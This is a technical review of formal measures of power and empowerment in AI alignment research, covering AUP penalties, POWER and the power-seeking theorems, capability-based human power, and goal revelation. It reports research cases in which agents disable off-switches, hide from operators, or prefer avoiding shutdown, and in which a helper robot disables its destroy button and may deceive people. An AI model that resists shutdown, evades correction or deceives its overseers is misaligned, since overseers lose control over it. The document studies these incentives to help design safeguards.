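Some researchers train AI assistants to maximise a person's empowerment, so that the assistant can help without having to guess what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests in simulations how this affects other people nearby. A user and a bystander move towards changing goals on a five-by-five grid scattered with boxes and walls. The assistant can move boxes and learns to help only the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if their total empowerment over the episode, with later steps counting for less, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random.

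Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They also trained assistants to pursue the user's inferred goal instead. The bystander lost empowerment in these shares of the layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
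| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost empowerment in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them never helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The bystander can lose the same amount of empowerment whether the assistant removes interference as a means to its goal or blocks them as a side effect of where it stands.

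The percentages show how often the bystander lost empowerment, but not how much. The published procedure also tries each first move equally often, then has everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. The result therefore reflects the position the assistant has left the bystander in, but not what the assistant would do next.

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Shah and colleagues build the conflict between agents into the formula by treating other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel.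 They simulated two linked pendulums, each maximising its own empowerment. One pendulum came to dominate the other when their strengths were unequal, and the two cooperated when their strengths were similar.

### Bits and wants

Empowerment is most plausible as a measure of control when an agent's effects are weak or unpredictable. If a device can flip a lamp's switch, but a loose wire means the switch only slightly changes the chance of light, the device has causal influence over the lamp but almost no empowerment. High empowerment requires an agent to be able to produce outcomes that an observer could tell apart, which is much closer to choosing an outcome than to merely changing one.

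But the number of bits does not depend on whether anyone wants the outcomes. A device that sees W and can aim for either state of the lamp, but misfires in 18% of rounds, has 0.32 bits, the same as the bulb-smasher. Someone who wants light gets it 82% of the time from this device and at most half the time from the bulb-smasher. The bulb-smasher is better for someone who wants darkness, because it can produce darkness every time.

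Klyubin and colleagues accept that empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they are useful. If an animal living in total darkness could produce a flash that it could see, that ability would add to its empowerment even if it had no use. By the same reasoning, a device that can play any of eight ringtones has 3 bits of empowerment, and a device that can either black out a city or leave the power on has 1. Song and colleagues point out that in a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Because empowerment doesn't depend on goals, an agent can even have more of it in a world where it can reach none of its goals than in one where it can reach some. To learn whether an agent can get what it or anyone else wants, an analyst also has to specify what the outcomes are worth.

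## Attainable utility and the average-value measure of power

An agent's attainable utility is the most value it could get from a given state under a given reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Unlike a measure in bits, it depends on what the outcomes are worth. Someone who values a lit lamp could get the full reward every round from a device that sees W and can use both switch positions, but only half the reward on average from one with a jammed switch.

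The AI researcher Alexander Turner and various co-authors have used attainable utility in two ways that are easy to confuse. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a way of training an agent that deducts reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. POWER, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures the level of attainable utility in a state, averaged over many possible goals.

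### A penalty for changing what the agent could achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the worry that designers often specify the wrong reward. A factory robot with a faulty reward function might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair it. Broken equipment hinders many goals besides the intended one. An agent that kept its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals would therefore probably keep its ability to pursue the intended one, even if nobody had yet specified it.

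The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most value the agent could get for auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and afterwards acted as well as possible for that reward. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

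R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the ordinary task reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the penalty.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though an agent becoming better at the right task seems harmless. Turner and colleagues defend counting gains with the example of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Once off, it could achieve nothing, so hiding from the operators would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from hiding.

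In the stairs example, suppose W is at 1, doing nothing leaves D at 0, and the device sees W in every round. The lamp will then be lit if the device does nothing. Let the auxiliary rewards for light and darkness be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. Setting D to 1 makes the lamp dark for one round, after which the same options are available as before. The average penalty per auxiliary reward, before scaling, is 0.3. Smashing the bulb also makes the lamp dark in the next round, but it permanently removes the option of light, and its average penalty is 1.65. A measure of influence based only on the next round would give both actions the same score.

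The penalty does not distinguish the keeper from the copier. The keeper has to move its switch away from 0 whenever W is 0, and the copier has to whenever W is 1, so each incurs the penalty of 0.3 in half of the rounds. The penalty does not include the task reward, so it is the same whether a change was the agent's goal or a side effect.

AUP also protects only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out in designing safeguards for the people an AI system affects. An action that ruined someone else's plans would escape the penalty if it left the agent's auxiliary values unchanged.

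### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five very small grid worlds, each built around one kind of mistake:

- **Options.** The agent can reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out again.
- **Damage.** A person paces across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction.** The episode ends unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps.
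- **Offset.** The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and might then put it back to cancel the penalty.
- **Interference.** A pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent can block it.

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and had 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers also recorded a penalty of 2, hidden from the agent, for the side effect. For each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random. The agent explored randomly for 4,000 episodes, then mostly took the actions it estimated to be best for another 2,000.

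The simplest version of AUP, which learned by trial and error without a model of the world, failed only where comparing values one step ahead was not enough. In Correction, suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the off-switch immediately gives a value of 250, while doing nothing gives 249 because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of the 250 if it were switched off. A second version used a perfect model to compare the auxiliary values after several further steps of doing nothing, so its penalty reflected the full difference.

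Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Since none of them described the side effect, this supports the idea that very different goals depend on the same things. But the penalty also discouraged the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly λ. With the default λ of 0.67, finishing still gave a net reward of 0.33. With any λ above 1, the agent never finished.

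The next test was in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reduced the auxiliary set to a single randomly generated reward function. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, but somewhat less efficiently. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both sets of experiments and describes the resulting behaviour as conservative and option-preserving.

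These results show that penalizing changes in ability can make simple agents more careful. They are weaker evidence that the penalty measures power, because the researchers scored it by how often an agent pushed crates or disturbed patterns, not by how much the agent could have achieved. Later work has moved further from measuring power. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's comparison with a cautious default action but replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. They do so partly because AUP requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary reward and offers no principled way to choose λ. Their penalty measures how differently the overseers rate two actions, which may have nothing to do with what the agent can achieve.

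### Penalising gains towards the agent's own goal

Turner came to think that random auxiliary goals were the wrong place to look for power in a highly capable agent. Agents mostly gain power to get more of what they themselves want, and a clever one might do so in ways that the auxiliary goals failed to register. The alternative was to put the agent's own reward function into the penalty and count only gains. In its simplest form, the adjusted reward is

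R(s, a) − λ × max(0, Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅))

where Q_R is the agent's attainable utility for its own task. Of the two uses of attainable utility, this variant of AUP comes closest to asking whether an agent gains power for its own ends.

The variant separates the keeper from the copier. Measures of influence, controllability, regulation and empowerment do not separate devices with the same equipment. Suppose the bulb has burnt out and a device can replace it while still working its switch. The keeper earns its reward from light, so a new bulb makes a large difference to what it can attain. The copier gains nothing from a new bulb because it earns its reward from matching the switches. The variant would therefore penalise the keeper for changing the bulb, but not the copier.

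The size of the keeper's penalty depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means the keeper could still change the bulb one round later, the gain from changing it now is only 0.9, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it means leaving the bulb dead for ever, the gain is 9. Because of the same weakness, the off-switch in Correction received almost no penalty.

The variant can separate the devices only because the analyst supplies each device's goal as an input. It then calculates which changes serve that goal, so it could not help someone who had only a log of the two devices' behaviour and wanted to know which was which. It also penalises ordinary progress, since any useful action is better for the task than waiting. Turner's later refinements tried to penalise only increases in the agent's ability to earn reward later, and not the reward it earns immediately.

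Other researchers objected that the variant gives up what made AUP attractive. If the copier smashed the bulb, its own attainable utility would not change, so the variant would not penalize the damage. The original penalty, with random auxiliary rewards, would be 1.65. The objection seems right, and it means that the original penalty discourages side effects, while the variant discourages gaining the means to an end. At the time of the objection, the own-goal variant had been tested only in the off-switch gridworld.

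Turner has since rejected the assumption that the reward used in training defines the trained system's goal, and now describes reward as something that shapes behaviour during training. If he is right, Q_R may measure a system's ability to reach a goal it does not have.

### POWER: averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper they revised and published in 2021, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals, and a person in chains has little power because restraint hinders most goals. To turn this into a number, they choose a distribution over reward functions and average the best value the agent could get:

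POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s for reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. The calculation requires the states and actions, their transition probabilities, γ and the distribution of rewards.

The stairs example illustrates both adjustments to the plain average. Suppose a reward function gives 0.8 for light and 0.3 for darkness, γ is 0.9, and the device sees W. From the next round on, the device can have light every time, which is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The total is 8.0 if the lamp is lit now and 7.5 if it is dark. These totals differ only because of the lamp's present state, which the device can no longer change. Subtracting the current reward leaves 7.2 in both cases. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, here one ninth, then converts this total into a reward per round of 0.8. Without this factor, the score would grow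 indefinitely as γ approached 1.

Suppose the rewards for light and darkness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A device that sees W can always produce the outcome with the larger reward, which averages 2/3. A device that cannot see W gets light half the time whatever it does, so its expected reward is the mean of the two rewards, which averages 1/2. POWER assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so the second figure extends the definition to an agent with less information.

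| Version of POWER | Stuck | Flipper | Keeper | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions of D allowed, W seen | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both positions of D allowed, W not seen | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the positions and information each device has | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The rule each device in fact follows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows describe the stairs rather than the device, because the definition assumes the best possible policy for each reward function. If each device is restricted to its own equipment, POWER picks out the two that could bring about whichever lamp state someone chose, as empowerment does under the same restriction. POWER also indicates how much the choice is worth. Unlike empowerment, it doesn't require a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues criticise that requirement because in some environments the number of bits rises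 and falls for ever as the horizon grows.

The last row comes from a modified definition for agents that are less than perfect. A person's possible policies include one that picks the winning lottery ticket, and ordinary POWER counts it, though nobody would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. The modified definition replaces the best policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually come up with. In the example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, two of which lead to special end states that it will almost certainly never find by chance. For uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 while it knows nothing and acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent can choose among the three end states that are easy to find, and would reach 5/6 if it could choose among all five.

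Under this definition the keeper as installed scores 1/2, because it lights the lamp even when darkness would be worth more. If the devices could relearn from each new reward, the keeper and the copier would both score 2/3. The modified score therefore measures how well a system can adapt to new goals. A system that pursued one goal skillfully but could not be redirected would score poorly, and it could also score poorly on effective empowerment.

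### POWER and luck

Oberman wants any measure of power to track steering rather than luck, and argues that POWER fails this test. A state that gave an agent a lot of reward whatever it did would have high POWER, even though the agent would not be steering anything.

The objection is correct about the zero point, since a device with no power can still have positive POWER. The stuck device on the stairs has no choice, but its POWER is 1/2 because that is the average value of a random reward.

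When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, one state can score higher than another only because the agent there is better able to suit its policy to the reward. All states have the same expected reward, so any single policy chosen in advance has the same expected value per round. In Turner and colleagues' examples, the score rises as the agent has more choice. A state the agent can never leave scores 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state scores about 0.59 if the agent can stay there or move to a neighboring state from which it must return immediately. If it can also stay in the neighboring state, the score is 2/3.

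The connection fails when the reward distribution is skewed, as the paper acknowledges. If all the reward lies on a state that the agent can never leave, that state has the highest POWER. For the lamp, suppose that almost everyone prefers light, so that the reward for light is uniform between 0.9 and 1 and the reward for darkness is uniform between 0 and 0.1. A lamp wired permanently on then scores 0.95, the same as the lamp on the stairs with a device that reads W and can turn the lamp on or off.

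A possible repair is to subtract the value that would be available without any choice. That could be either the value of the best single policy an agent could fix before learning which reward function applied, or the value of a default, such as leaving D at 0.

| With the skewed rewards | POWER | Less the best policy fixed in advance | Less the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp wired permanently on | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
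| Lamp on the stairs, W seen | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lamp on the stairs, W not seen | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions correctly give 0 to the lamp with no working switch. Subtracting the best fixed policy also gives 0 to the device that sees W, because the ability to produce darkness has no value when everyone wants light. With uniform rewards, the same device would score 1/6. Subtracting the default gives the device 0.45 for making an unreliable lamp reliable, which seems closer to what people mean by power. But it brings back the problem of choosing a default, and choosing "always lit" would again give the device no power.

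The luck objection is a good reason not to read POWER as an absolute amount or use it with a lopsided distribution, but a much weaker reason to reject comparisons between states under identically distributed rewards. Neither repair would satisfy Oberman entirely, since he also objects to any measure that needs a distribution of goals when the person has only one set of values.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

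POWER describes what an agent could do from a state. Whether an agent would try to reach states with high POWER is a separate question, which the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* address by counting reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go left to room A or right to a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. It stays forever in whichever room it enters, and it cares about long-run average reward. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways. A is the best room in two of these assignments, and B or C is best in the other four. The proof pairs each assignment where A is best with the one produced by swapping A's and B's rewards, where B is best. The two assignments where C is best are left over. Going right also leads to more POWER, because it keeps two rooms available instead of one.

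The theorems generalise this argument. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, setting ties aside. Under further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for most shuffles. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the best policies tend to avoid any one state it can never leave, as long as it could settle in several others. Shutdown is usually such a state. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is better under most reward functions, even those that don't resemble the game's real score.

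An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. POWER averages how much value an agent can attain from a state, whereas the probability of being optimal measures only how often an action is best. A state's high POWER therefore does not by itself show that even a perfectly rational agent would seek it.

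The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much these theorems reveal about real AI systems in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) and *Instrumental Convergence and Power-Seeking* (2026). According to Oberman, the main criticism is that the results are general because of the distribution of goals they assume. Developers do not assign rewards to states by shuffling them. If they reliably chose goals from the minority that favour shutdown when asked, the theorems would still hold but would not help predict how their systems behave. Turner and colleagues grant much of this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that trained systems seldom follow optimal policies.

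Thorstad's criticism applies to the tendency but hardly to the ability. A device that observes W can make the lamp light or dark regardless of how its designers chose its goal. The distribution of rewards affects the POWER value of this ability, but the ability itself depends on the device and the wiring.

### Comparing sets of options

An analyst can compare abilities without a distribution over values by checking whether one set of options contains another. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. In this approach, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. Oberman shows that the equivalent comparison for Markov decision processes holds exactly when the first position is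 at least as good for every set of values. Averages such as POWER can therefore never reverse a ranking by inclusion.

For one round of the lamp, a lottery is a probability of light. A device that sees W can produce any probability from 0 to 1, while one that cannot see W can produce only ½ and so has less power. A lamp wired permanently on can produce only the probability 1, which is also less than the full range. Under inclusion, a lucky position therefore does not count as a powerful one, whatever rewards people attach to light.

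Comparing devices by whether one's range of achievable probabilities contains the other's leaves many pairs unranked. The bulb-smasher can produce any probability of light from 0 to ½. A device that could only wire the lamp permanently on, or leave it alone, could produce any probability from ½ to 1. Neither range contains the other. POWER gives both devices 7/12 under uniform rewards but ranks the second device higher under the skewed rewards, so the difference in ranking comes from the reward distribution, not the devices.

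Tarsney proves that this gap is unavoidable when predicting behaviour. No notion of power that is useful for most final goals can rank every pair of options, so in many situations knowing that agents tend to seek power does not help predict what one will do. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because that position offers almost everything the alternatives do. Even then, inferring behaviour from ability relies on what Tarsney calls a substantive assumption, that the agent maximises expected utility. The set of lotteries alone does not establish this, because the keeper and the copier have the same set and each uses only one lottery from it.

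## Measures based on reaching or guaranteeing a goal

POWER averages over reward functions, most of which nobody holds. A more concrete approach is to list goals someone might have and calculate the chance of reaching each. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed such a measure for people who live alongside AI systems. They want those systems to preserve and increase human power, by which they mean the ability to attain a wide range of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the measure and derived most of its form from axioms. Oberman's measure of a person's power also depends on what the person wants, but it counts only what the person can guarantee.

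### Capability and individual power

In this approach, a goal is a set of states, namely those in which the person would have what they wanted. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if s already fulfils g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without fulfilling g
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′ in all other cases

To calculate the average, the analyst predicts what the person would do if they were pursuing g, and what everyone else, including the AI system, would do meanwhile. The analyst does not need to know which goal the person actually has. Capability is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.9 and the person would certainly reach the goal in two steps, their capability is 0.81.

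Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ ( sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ )

Someone who could attain any one of eight goals with certainty and without delay has 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham justify each part of the formula by a requirement. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach must leave the score unchanged, so the formula sums the capabilities instead of averaging them. Shrinking every capability by the same factor must not change which of two situations scores higher, so the formula uses a power of C. The scores of independent situations must add up, so the formula takes a logarithm. For example, if a device has 1 bit when it can set the lamp on one staircase, it should have 2 bits when it can set the lamps on two separate staircases, because it could then produce any of four combinations.

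The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 because the measure is meant to favour reliable choices over gambles. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that can lead to four outcomes in all. With an exponent of 1, both choices would score 1 bit. With an exponent of 2, the choice between certain outcomes still scores 1 bit, but the choice between coin tosses scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

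### The lamp with an exponent of 2

In a simple example without the discount, the list contains two goals, that the lamp is lit or that it is dark in the next round. The measure was designed for people, but we can apply it to a device on the stairs by treating the device as the person.

| Device | Capability for light | Capability for darkness | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that could pursue either goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
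| Keeper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flipper | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Stuck | ½ | ½ | −1 |

The keeper scores log₂(1 + 0) = 0 because it follows the same rule whichever goal we assign it. The flipper scores log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1. If we allowed the keeper and the copier to relearn for each goal, both would move to the top row. Individual power therefore measures whether a system could bring about a chosen outcome, which is the second of the four questions, but the result depends on whether "pursuing a goal" includes retraining.

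Heitzig and Potham chose the exponent 2 because it makes the scores in this table symmetric. With k outcomes, full choice scores log₂ k, an outcome fixed in advance scores 0, and pure chance scores −log₂ k. With an exponent of 3, the flipper would score −2. Their 2026 version normally prevents negative scores by requiring the goals to cover every state, including the present one, so the person has always attained at least one goal. The flipper scores −1 here only because both goals concern the next round.

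A score of 0 means that the outcome is predictable, whatever the reason. A person with no switch also scores 0 if the lamp is wired to stay on permanently. Rewiring an unpredictable lamp so that it was always lit would raise that person's score from −1 to 0, although they still couldn't choose anything. Individual power therefore partly shares the problem of luck that Oberman finds in POWER.

Individual power can distinguish between devices that have the same empowerment. A device that can aim for either state of the lamp but misfires in 18% of rounds has 0.32 bits of empowerment, the same as the device that can only smash the bulb. The first device has a capability of 0.82 for each goal, which gives it 0.43 bits of individual power. The bulb-smasher has a capability of 1 for darkness but only ½ for light, which gives it 0.32 bits. The exponent narrows this gap because it favours certainty.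 With an exponent of 3, the bulb-smasher would have more individual power, with 0.17 bits against 0.14.

### Reaching a goal and keeping it

Capability requires reaching a goal only once, while control also requires maintaining the outcome. The difference matters when the lamp runs for many rounds. Suppose one goal is for the lamp to be lit in some later round and the other is for it to be dark in some later round, with a discount factor of 0.9. The flipper eventually reaches both goals, so its capability for each is 0.82 and its individual power is 0.42 bits. The keeper reaches the first goal at once but never reaches the second, and its individual power is −0.30 bits. As the discount factor approaches 1, the flipper's individual power approaches 1 bit, the same as for a device that could hold the lamp in either state.

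An analyst can use individual power to measure the ability to hold an outcome steady, but only with goals that require it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) allows such goals, since a goal can cover a whole course of events, such as never entering a room. If the goals are "lit in all of the next ten rounds" and "dark in all of the next ten rounds", and there is no discount, the flipper has a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving each and scores −19 bits. The keeper scores 0, and a device that could pursue either goal scores 1.

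### Human error and the AI's incentives

Because capability depends on what a person would actually do, it can account for mistakes. Suppose someone picking from a menu is ten times as likely to choose the item they want as any other particular item. With nine items, they get what they want 56% of the time, and their individual power is 1.47 bits. With a hundred items, they get it 9% of the time, and their power falls to −0.25 bits. Empowerment would rise from 3.17 to 6.64 bits, because it is calculated as if the person could select any item at will. Heitzig and Potham show that this person's individual power is highest with nine items.

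They reach a similar result for commands. If a person gives the wrong command a tenth of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that maximised the person's power would ask for confirmation once before obeying. A robot that maximised empowerment instead would have no reason to ask.

Other incentives are less welcome. In another model, a robot that helps a person can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, it leaves the pause button working only while the person's chance of pressing it in any step is below about one in eleven. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them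 coordinate. A high score for human power is therefore compatible with an AI system that resists and deceives people.

### Goal revelation

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place a third quantity between individual power and empowerment. They call it goal revelation and define it as the mutual information

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s)

where G is the goal the person is pursuing and ξ is the sequence of states that follows s over a fixed number of steps. An observer who considers N goals equally likely starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty about the goal. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that the observer would gain by watching what happens.

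If the keeper had a dial marked "lit" and "dark", anyone watching the lamp could tell which setting the user had chosen, so goal revelation would be 1 bit. The ordinary keeper has no dial, and an observer can learn nothing about what anyone wanted by watching its lamp, so goal revelation is 0.

The three measures form a chain:

floor calculated from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

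The floor is a number of bits that rises as individual power rises. The proof has three steps:

1. The observer guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, which is at least a fraction 2^I / N of the time, where I is individual power. A result called Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum number of bits, because nobody could guess so well without information.
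2. The goal affects the world only through the person's actions. What happens therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit.
3. The person's actual way of acting is one of the many ways of acting that empowerment considers when it looks for the maximum. It can't transmit more than that maximum.

The proof assumes that the goals are equally likely, that no course of events fulfils two of them, and that none is guaranteed at the start. It also uses a version of empowerment in which the person can respond to events. With two goals, a 90% chance of reaching whichever goal the person pursues, and an exponent of 1, the lower bound is 0.53 bits.

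Individual power itself does not belong at the bottom of the chain. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, it averaged 1.23, more than twice the average empowerment of 0.59 bits, because it adds up the chances of success over all the goals, including the unlikely ones.

### The toggle board

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. To show that high empowerment does not imply high revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person standing in a hub with four rooms around it. Each of the person's possible goals is to be in a particular room. There is also a board of seven on-off toggles, unrelated to any of these goals. The person has three steps, and a robot decides whether the doors or the toggles respond.

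| What responds | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the chosen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

If the toggles respond, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each step. These eight options over three steps make 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits, but the person can't enter any room. If the doors respond, there are only 13 histories, because the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never leave the hub. The person can now reach any goal with certainty, but a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would still choose the toggles. Adding toggles or steps can make this mistake arbitrarily large.

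This makes precise the worry that empowerment counts useless options, although whether the toggles are useless depends on the goal list. Someone who enjoyed making patterns on the board could reasonably object if the robot froze it.

### The scrambled interface

High revelation does not imply success either. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface gives the person the one they are aiming for 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in a way that is the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal when the interface works and learns nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If the two successful outcomes are swapped, a person who aims for one goal gets the other 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal just as often, so revelation remains 0.9 bits, but success falls from 90% to 0 and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

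The person is then in the position of Dahl's father, whose request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming.

The example assumes that the person keeps operating the interface as if nothing had changed. Someone who noticed the swap could aim for the opposite of what they wanted, and their success would return to 90%. So anyone calculating capability must decide whether the person would notice. Almost anyone would notice a reversed dial on a lamp, but someone whose assistant subtly misdirects a long project might not find out until the end.

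### The simulation

The two counterexamples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person chose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. These outcomes were also the person's five possible goals, and the person always took the action most likely to produce their current goal.

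The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 were revelation, and the floor averaged 0.274 bits. The same state was best by both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and by both revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so these rates are better than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare them to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the differences were mostly small. The state with the highest floor ranked, on average, at about the 96th percentile for revelation. But these environments contained no useless options or swapped outcomes. The simulation therefore shows how well the measures agree when nothing is working against the person, whereas they are most needed when something is.

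### Estimating revelation from logs

Logs of real use cannot reveal individual power directly, because they record what people did in pursuit of the goals they had and not what they would have done in pursuit of others. Goal revelation is easier to bound. Let p be the share of sessions in which people got what they were trying to get, and q the chance that a session fulfils a goal picked at random from the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

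Rev ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose there are four goals and every session fulfils exactly one, so that q is ¼. If people succeed 90% of the time, revelation is at least 1.37 bits. If they succeed 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, the bound is 0. If they never succeed, the bound rises to 0.42 bits, because a system that always avoids what people want still reveals something about their goals. An auditor should therefore report the success rate, p, next to the bound. The auditor also needs to know which goal each person was pursuing, and many logs do not record this.

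Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system but advise against training the system on it, because a system rewarded based on the measurement would corrupt it.

### A person who follows advice

Individual power takes the AI system's behaviour as given. Oberman instead assumes that the system might do anything within its reach. In his model, a person follows an AI advisor's message a fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts on their own plan. Someone who uses an assistant for driving directions might check every route at first, then stop because it is usually right. A year later, ε has risen and they can't work out the route without the assistant, though their goals haven't changed.

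Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this situation:

1. It must not depend on a distribution over reward functions, since the person has only one set of values.
2. It must track steering and not luck.
3. It must be exactly 0 for an advisor whose messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly if the person follows every message.
4. It must yield a loss, meaning the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they attain on the actual course of events.

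He uses the advisor's deviation from the person's default course to meet the third condition, and the person's guaranteed value to meet the fourth. Neither measure requires a distribution over rewards. He rejects empowerment under the fourth condition because a loss measured in bits does not show what the person can no longer get.

The guaranteed value is

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ)

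Here x is the current state, π is the person's plan, σ is the advisor's policy for sending messages, and V is the value of the result by the person's own standards. The person picks the plan that does best against the most harmful messages the advisor could send. This calculation treats ε as fixed, although ε changes over time in the full model.

Suppose a person who can see W operates the lamp's switch and wants light. The worst advisor always recommends the position that makes the lamp dark. The person follows this advice a fraction ε of the time, so they can guarantee light with probability 1 − ε. A person who wanted darkness could guarantee it with the same probability.

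### Why the guarantee cannot rise with reliance

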